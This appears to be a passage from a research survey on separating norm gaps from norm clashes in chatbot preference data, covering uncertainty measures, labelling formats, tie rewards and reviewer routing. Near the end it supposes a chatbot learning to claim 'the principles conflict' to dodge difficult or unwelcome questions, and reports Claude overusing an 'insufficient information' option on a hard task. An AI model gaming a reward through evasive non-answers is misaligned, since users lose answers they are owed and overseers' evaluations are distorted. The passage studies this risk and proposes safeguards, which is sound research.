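Hu and Khan illustrate the difference with a classifier trained only on restaurant reviews that labels text as positive or negative. "This restaurant is bad. Yet its food is acceptable considering the low price" contains evidence for both labels, so dissonance should be high. "Deep learning is data hungry" contains no evidence for either, so vacuity should be high, but an ordinary classifier might give it a 99% probability of being a positive review. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2020) points out that entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is equally high for conflicting evidence and for no evidence, because it depends only on the average probabilities.

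A neural network has to predict the counts for a new text because it has no observations of that text to add up, and ordinary labels don't show whether those predictions are right. Hu and Khan therefore train the network to give high vacuity to texts unlike its training data. They add one term to the training penalty that lowers vacuity on familiar texts and another that raises it on unrelated texts from another dataset and on deliberately distorted examples.

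High vacuity thus marks an unfamiliar case, which is different from a norm gap. A reaction to a new drug may have high vacuity even though every principle favours the doctor. The two wordings of the headache advice may be a norm gap the model has seen thousands of times. If 1,000 annotators compare them and all choose "tie", the model has strong evidence that people are indifferent, and both vacuity and dissonance should be near zero.

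It gets this result only if "tie" is one of the possible answers. The table shows the results for other ways of recording the same 1,000 ties, and for 1,000 annotators who are firmly divided.

| Labels | How the counts record them | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ties | "Tie" is a third answer | 0.003 | 0 |
| 1,000 ties | Half a vote for each response | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 ties | Discarded | 1 | 0 |
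| 500 for A and 500 for B | "Tie" is a third answer | 0.003 | 0.997 |

Splitting the ties makes a trivial choice look like a strong disagreement, and discarding them makes a very familiar pair look unfamiliar. A thousand forced choices made at random would also give a dissonance close to 1. So dissonance measures conflict between labels, not between reasons. If 1,000 torn annotators all press "tie", a serious norm clash gets the same low dissonance as the choice between the two wordings.

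Research on these measures is still mostly about classification. For example, *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) presents heat maps that show which parts of an image lack evidence and which support competing labels. A similar map for text might highlight the phrases that pull a judgement in opposite directions, which would be easier for a reviewer to check than a single number.

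### An answer for options that can't be compared

Drago, Mussi and colleagues allow four answers (prefer A, prefer B, indifferent and incomparable), so the label itself distinguishes a gap from a clash. People can call two options incomparable because they lack information or because each option is better in some ways, and Drago and colleagues model only the second reason. They cite an experiment in which people who could put off a choice chose more consistently than people who had to choose, which is some reason to think the extra answers improve the other labels too.

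Their method starts with an expert who compares pairs of action sequences, such as two routes through a maze. Each option has a hidden score on each objective. For a given pair, the model calculates how much better A is than B on every objective and uses these differences to give each answer a strength:

prefer A: half the sum of the differences

prefer B: minus half the sum of the differences

indifferent: α

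incomparable: β + γ × spread

Here the spread is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the average difference. The constants α and β set how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ sets the sensitivity to conflict. The probability of each answer is e raised to its strength, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all four answers. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's formula.

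Suppose the two objectives are caution and quick relief, A is "see a doctor" and B is "take an aspirin". If A scores 4 higher on caution and 4 lower on relief, the differences sum to 0 and the spread is the square root of 32, or about 5.7. The table uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and the differences are invented.

| Pair | Caution, relief | Prefer A | Prefer B | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
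| Two wordings of the same advice | 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| Doctor or aspirin | 4, −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| The same, after a month of headaches | 6, −2 | 27% | <1% | 10% | 62% |
| A reply better than its rival on both | 4, 4 | 94% | <1% | 5% | 2% |

The model separates a norm gap from a norm clash well, but equal merit would look the same as a gap because the difference is zero in both cases.

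Drago and colleagues learn the hidden scores by assuming that each is a weighted sum of known features and searching for the weights that make the expert's answers most likely. The search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. They prove that this may add an error that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. They give an efficient procedure that avoids the problem for two objectives, but leave the case of three open.

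This gives a separate score for each objective. Standard methods can use these scores to produce a set of strategies for different priorities instead of a single best strategy. For health advice, one strategy might lean towards caution and another towards quick relief.

The answers always identify the sum of the objectives, but whether they identify each objective depends on how many there are. With two, enough varied comparisons determine both, except for the scale of the conflict between them and which objective is which. Someone would still have to look at the scores to recognize that one objective is about caution. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict exactly the same answers, so the data can't identify the individual objectives.

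Drago and colleagues illustrated this with a small simulation. They generated 5,000 comparisons of routes through a five-by-five grid, using a simulated expert that followed their model, and averaged the results of ten runs. With two objectives, reaching a target in the bottom corner and staying in the top row, the method recovered the first almost exactly and the general pattern of the second. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, the method wrongly assigned part of the obstacle penalty to the other two, and the map for the top-row objective also rewarded the target. Because the expert was built to fit the model, the simulation doesn't test whether people answer this way.

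The model also doesn't scale well to a realistic list of principles. The spread is large when objectives disagree, but also when A is better on every objective by very different amounts. With two or three objectives, some values of γ make "incomparable" the most likely answer for strong conflicts but never for a reply that is better on everything. With four or more, as in the worked example using net and total evidence, no value of γ does both.

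The model also has a problem with labels from a group, because it describes a single expert. Suppose half of the annotators firmly prefer the doctor, half firmly prefer the aspirin, and nobody answers "indifferent" or "incomparable". The best fit for that pair sets every difference to zero, since this gives the two unused answers the least probability. With the constants above, the model then predicts that "indifferent" is the most common answer.

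### The headache example in each format

The table shows what four of these formats would give for the headache examples if the judges and labels are accurate and the torn annotators press "tie" when that is the closest available answer.

| Case | Tie option (Davidson, ν = 1) | Principles with a relevance mark | Evidence counts with a tie answer | Four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings (gap) | Tie 50%, each reply 25% | No principle is relevant to the choice | Strong belief in a tie | Mostly "indifferent" |
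| Aspirin or ibuprofen (equal merit) | The same | Accuracy is relevant and rates both alike | Strong belief in a tie | Mostly "indifferent" |
| Aspirin or doctor, annotators torn (clash) | The same | "Be helpful" favours the aspirin, "refer to experts" the doctor | Strong belief in a tie | Mostly "incomparable" |
| Aspirin or doctor, annotators evenly divided | The same | As in the row above | High dissonance | Mostly "indifferent", wrongly |
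| Reaction to a new drug (unfamiliar) | Could be anything | "Refer to experts" favours the doctor | High vacuity | Could be anything |

An AI judge using the principles may get the right answer about the new drug, because it can apply "refer to experts" to a drug it has never heard of. But the principles don't indicate that the case is unfamiliar, so a judge that misunderstands the reaction could be confidently wrong.

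In the comparison below, "yes" means that a method's output can in principle single out the case. None of these studies measured how well its output format separates gaps from clashes in ordinary preference data.

| Method | Gap | Clash | Equal merit | Divided annotators | Unfamiliar case | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | No | No | No | No | One forced choice per pair |
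| Rao-Kupper or Davidson | No | No | No | No | No | One choice from three answers |
| Mean and variance | No | No | No | Yes | No | Several annotators per pair, who also report ties and strength of preference |
| Principles without a relevance mark | No | Yes | No | No | No | A list of principles, and a judgement of each response under each one |
| Principles with a relevance mark | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | The same, plus a relevance judgement for each principle and pair |
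| Evidence counts with a tie answer | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Many labels on the same or similar pairs, plus a set of unrelated texts |
| Four answers | No | Yes | No | No | No | One choice from four answers, by annotators who understand the difference |

No method covers every case, but a developer could in theory separate all five by using both principles with a relevance mark, which describe the reasons, and evidence counts, which describe the annotators and the training data. Buyl and colleagues needed nearly 800,000 judgements to sort 18,776 pairs into consensus, conflict and indifference, because they tested each pair against 21 principles in two presentation orders, and a separate question about relevance would add more. Collecting that many judgements is practical with an AI judge but not with paid annotators, who could at most check a sample.

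## Ways to act on the difference

Telling a norm gap from a norm clash is useful only if the developer treats the two differently. Suppose a developer has flagged two pairs of answers about headaches. One pair gives the same advice in different words, and the other sets "take an aspirin" against "see a doctor". The developer can act when collecting data, when training the chatbot, or when deciding how the chatbot should answer users. Many of the remedies are only proposals, and most of the tests were done on related problems.

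| Stage | Case | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Gap | Write a rule | Tested on questions about images |
| Collecting data | Gap | Drop the pair | Common for ties, effect on gaps unclear |
| Collecting data | Clash | State which principle comes first | Part of published specifications, effect on labels unclear |
| Collecting data | Clash | Ask more annotators | Measures a split but doesn't settle it |
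| Training | Gap | Give both replies the same reward | Tested on automatically chosen ties |
| Training | Clash | Weight the principles | Simulated |
| Training | Clash | Send the pair to a reviewer | Tested on another kind of conflict, with AI models as reviewers |
| Training | Clash | Train towards a set policy | Common practice, effect on clashes unclear |
| Answering users | Gap | Choose freely | Proposed |
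| Answering users | Clash | Ask, present both sides or defer | Tested only on conflicting facts |

### Collecting the data

When there is a norm gap, the developer should first ask whether the choice matters. If nobody minds which wording the chatbot uses, the developer can safely drop the pair, which keeps an arbitrary label out of the training data. If somebody minds, one new rule can settle every similar pair, and the results from Pradhan and colleagues' image questions suggest that annotators would follow it.

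It also makes sense to deal with gaps first, as Ke and colleagues did by revising their guidelines before the main round of labelling. There is little point in paying several people to label the same item if one more sentence in the guidelines would have prevented their disagreement.

For cases where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, recommends guidelines specific to the developer's policy and labels for individual rules, but it doesn't test either. With labels for individual rules, a developer who later changes the order of priority could work out the new overall labels without paying annotators again.

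More annotators give a better estimate of how people divide. If the public is evenly split over the aspirin and the doctor, a panel of four has a 50% chance of voting three to one, so a small panel can make a contested case look fairly settled. But adding annotators can't determine which side should win. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging can't resolve a disagreement like the one between their psychiatrists. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, a score neither would defend.

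Coyne finds that developers differ strikingly in how they choose and instruct annotators and in how they handle disagreement. The developers' technical reports often justify these choices only partly or not at all.

### Judgment Sieve: context or discussion

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) reports the most direct test of matching remedies to cases. Crowdworkers rated how similar two words are, or how toxic a Wikipedia comment is. Each worker marked the whole range of ratings they found acceptable instead of a single rating, which let Chen and Zhang measure two kinds of uncertainty.

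Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges, since a wide range suggests that the individual worker is unsure. Disagreement measures how much less the ranges overlap than randomly placed ranges of the same width would. The table gives three examples with two workers and a scale from 0 to 1.

| The two workers' ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 to 0.3, and 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
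| Both 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Each task had 50 items, with about five ratings per item in each of three conditions. One group of workers saw the bare item. A second group also saw context that Chen and Zhang had withheld from the first, either a sentence using the word or the comment that the Wikipedia comment replied to. A third group saw the bare item with new guidelines, which forty other workers had written after discussing their disagreements in small online chats. One guideline was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

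| Effect of the remedy | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Context, on ambiguity in the most ambiguous tenth of items | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| New guidelines, on disagreement in the most disputed tenth | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Context, on disagreement across all items | +2.1% | +3.5% |

Each remedy worked on the problem it was meant for. But a tenth of 50 items is only five, and items with extreme scores often look better when measured again, whatever the remedy. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the other remedy produced no significant drop on the same items.

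The remedies also had side effects. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines made individual workers less sure, perhaps by drawing attention to more ways words can be related. Context made "bank" and "money" harder to rate, because the example sentence was about the bank of a river. Disagreement rose after context was added everywhere, but the rise was not significant by Chen and Zhang's standard.

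They then simulated a targeted policy by reusing these ratings. They used the ratings made with context for the most ambiguous tenth of items, the ratings made with guidelines for the most disputed tenth of the rest, and the original ratings for all other items. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but not significantly. A large change was unlikely, since at most a fifth of the items got context or guidelines. So the study supports targeting the worst cases, but it doesn't establish that targeting is better overall.

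Ambiguity in this sense resembles a norm gap, since in both cases an individual lacks something needed to decide. With ambiguity the missing thing is a fact about the item, but no extra fact would settle a norm gap such as the choice between two wordings of the same headache advice. A torn annotator might also mark a wide range.

Disagreement doesn't always mean there is a norm clash, either. People who disagree about whether "light" and "dark" are similar mostly need a definition, and the discussions supplied one as a new rule, the usual remedy for a gap. The guidelines helped only half as much with toxicity, where people's values probably matter more. This result is consistent with new rules working less well on clashes, but two tasks aren't enough to show it.

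### Rewarding the two replies

The obvious way to handle a gap in training is to give both replies the same reward, so that the chatbot keeps using both. The rewards have to be very close. If λ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, is 0.1, a margin of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scored reply by about 7, so two wordings that started out equally common end up at 88% and 12%. A margin of 0.7, the average that Zhang and colleagues' majority-label model gave to agreed ties in MultiPref, would multiply the odds by about 1,000. A developer who wants variety therefore can't rely on an ordinary reward model to handle gaps, and has to train the reward model on them as ties or set small margins to zero.

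Annotators can also rate each response separately instead of choosing between them. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. The 107 prompts covered topics such as culture and religion, and three people rated the responses to each. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking a single winner would have discarded a response that most raters accepted.

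This number mostly shows that people accept many responses when they don't have to choose between them. The participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more approved responses anyway.

Acceptable replies don't always deserve equal rewards. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. If both answers earned the same reward, a chatbot might give one date to half of its users and the other date to the rest. A reply that explains both dates would be better than one that gives only one date.

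The same applies to many clashes. The developer could assign weights to caution and quick relief and use them to set the margin, but that still favours one of two incomplete replies. The developer could instead write down what the chatbot should do and reward a third reply that does it, such as "take an aspirin now, and see a doctor if the headaches keep coming back". Someone still has to choose the policy, but this makes the choice explicit.

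### Sending conflicts to a reviewer

A developer who doesn't want to set a general policy can send individual cases to a person. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, developed a way to select them by looking for conflicts between the reward model and the language model it is about to train. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses. Each response then gets a conflict score:

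conflict = size of (standardised reward − standardised log-probability)

Standardising means subtracting the average for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. A response whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average, but whose log-probability is 1 standard deviation below, has a conflict score of 2.5. The method also checks whether the two models rank the responses in different orders. It sends the prompts with the most conflict to reviewers, then retrains the reward model on their answers.

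To test it, Liu and colleagues trained a small reward model and a larger language model on mostly different categories of harm, leaving out several categories from both. They ran a similar test for helpfulness. The results below use GPT-4o in place of human reviewers and the highest conflict threshold for each task.

| Pairs sent for review | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
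|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random pairs | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| The same number of high-conflict pairs | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Selecting pairs by conflict clearly beat selecting them at random. Raising the threshold also improved the results, even though it meant reviewing fewer pairs, and Liu and colleagues take this as further support for the method. But results also improved when the random selections got smaller. The safety score for random selection improved from 1.89 to −1.46 when the threshold rose from 1.5 to 1.6, so something other than the choice of pairs must have contributed.

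The word "conflict" is misleading if it suggests a norm clash. Liu and colleagues argue that these conflicts often signal "shared ignorance", meaning that neither model has enough knowledge to judge the response. In one example, a user asks how to conceal the dumping of toxic chemicals. The reward model had never been trained on environmental damage, so it gave a high score to a response that explained how. The reviewer's job here is to supply the missing knowledge rather than weigh principles, which are in little doubt because avoiding harm and obeying the law both count against the response.

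In other conflicts, the reward model is right and can correct the language model. Liu and colleagues call this complementary knowledge. They find the two kinds of conflict hard to tell apart and recommend sending both for review.

The method could also miss real clashes. If both models have learned to favour the doctor over the aspirin, it will find no conflict, however divided people are. Gaps might produce false alarms, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences between near-identical wordings. If the two models order these wordings at random, the average conflict score is about 1.1, which is above the lowest threshold Liu and colleagues used for helpfulness but below the ones they used for safety.

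### Answering users

When a deployed chatbot meets a norm gap, it can just pick a reply. When norms clash, it could explain the case for each option, refer the user to someone better placed to decide, or ask a clarifying question, such as how long the user's headaches have lasted. Published specifications already contain rules on when to ask, but AI judges tend to give lower scores to replies that ask clarifying questions.

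There is some evidence that people like openness about conflicts. *MemToC* (2026) covers cases where a model's memory and a tool it consults give different answers. Two annotators chose the best action in 100 such cases without knowing which source was right. They generally preferred a response that pointed out the disagreement to one that silently picked a source. When neither source was right, they preferred a statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal. But users can check a disputed fact, while being told that two principles conflict may not help them choose.

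A chatbot can do any of this only if it notices that the answer is open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this in August on four models, all since superseded. They gave each model a person's ranking of items and asked questions that the ranking sometimes didn't answer.

Hosseini and colleagues test models on two kinds of question that resemble gaps and clashes, although they don't describe them that way. In the first, the model compares two items that are both missing from the ranking, so the ranking gives no basis for choosing, as in a gap. In the second, the model compares two bundles of ranked items. If the ranking is A, B, C, D, one bundle might contain A and D, the best and worst items, and the other B and C, the middle two. Each bundle has an advantage over the other, and the ranking doesn't show how to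 weigh them, as in a clash with no stated priority. The table shows how often each model recognised that the answer was open, for rankings of up to 50 items and prompts that asked for the answer "if known".

| Model | Two missing items | Two bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 7% |

The models were much better at detecting missing information than an unresolved trade-off. They nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had more than 20. In a closer analysis of the bundle questions, at most 17% of each model's responses mentioned that this rule was an assumption, and 70–100% of responses applied it silently. Letting the models write code didn't help, because their programs used the same assumption.

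Giving models an explicit option to answer "there is not enough information to decide" had mixed effects. In one task, they had to work out whether a set of comparisons, such as "A over B" and "B over C", implied that a person preferred one item to another. When the largest set of comparisons left the question open, Claude never recognised this without the option and almost always did with it. But when the answer followed from a long chain of comparisons, the option lowered Claude's accuracy from 100% to 33%, while Gemini's stayed at 100%. This was the only preference task in which Hosseini and colleagues saw the option overused, so overuse seems to be a particular risk when the answer is hard to find.

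### Is the distinction worth the cost?

The reason a choice was difficult matters in training, where a small difference in reward can set the answer for millions of users. For a single question about a headache, the objection that a chatbot has to answer anyway is fairly convincing. But the reason often suggests a better answer. A reply to the headache question can combine quick relief with caution, which isn't possible when the choice is between two wordings of the same advice.

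A second objection is that a single "undecided" flag may be enough. Flanigan and Si's simulation supports this, since separating indifference from conflict hardly improved estimates of a person's priorities. However, older research on choosing which examples to label found a large benefit from a similar distinction. Sharma and Bilgic (2016), in *Evidence-based uncertainty sampling for active learning*, trained simple classifiers on eight datasets, including ones about spam and thyroid disease. They took the examples a classifier was most uncertain about, then labelled either those with strong evidence on both sides or those with little evidence on either. Labelling the conflicting examples helped far more, and also beat ordinary uncertainty sampling, which ignores the reason for the uncertainty.

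This shows that two equally uncertain cases can differ in value, but it doesn't fully apply to norm clashes. Sharma and Bilgic found that the classifier had less training data near the conflicting examples, so part of the apparent conflict came from ignorance, and more labels could resolve it. More labels won't resolve a conflict between quick relief and caution. Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) also point out in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning* that the measure suits models in which each feature contributes separately, and that it ignores base rates. For example, it counts balanced test results for a rare disease as strong conflict, even though the patient almost certainly doesn't have the disease. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* extends the approach to deep networks, using vacuity and dissonance to choose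 examples.

The third objection is cost, and it is a good one for most pairs. It doesn't matter, for example, whether two recipes tied because of a gap or because they are equally good. But remedies cost money too, and sorting cases first can reduce that expense. In Chen and Zhang's study, five ratings cost about $2.50 to $3.50 per item, while discussions cost about $8 per item before bonuses. If sorting costs $3 per case and discussion costs $8, sorting first is cheaper than discussing every case as long as fewer than about 60% of them need discussion.

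That calculation assumes that cases are sorted accurately, because a missorted case gets the wrong remedy. A developer who mistakes a clash for a gap may drop the pair or train the margin to zero, which leaves a contested question to the language model's earlier training. Mistaking a gap for a clash leads to an unnecessary discussion, and may produce a chatbot that presents both sides of a question about word order. The first mistake seems worse in training data because it is harder to notice, so it makes sense to treat doubtful cases there as possible clashes. But Zhang and colleagues' detectors for divided pairs would raise too many false alarms to choose remedies automatically. For now, the distinction is probably worth making only where the stakes are high or the same question comes up very often, with a person checking the result.

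A chatbot rewarded for pointing out clashes may learn to say "the principles conflict" whenever a question is difficult or unwelcome. It could nearly always find some weak principle on the other side. Claude's drop to 33% shows how a model can overuse a similar option even when the question has a definite answer.

One safeguard would be to make the chatbot name the two conflicting principles, say which reply each one favours, and explain why no stated priority settles the conflict. Xie and colleagues greatly reduced false reports by requiring Claude to prove each inconsistency it found in the Model Spec, but using this method for chatbots in use is still only a proposal. Developers would also need to test the chatbot on many questions with clear answers, because a chatbot that always announced a conflict would get a perfect score on a test containing only clashes.
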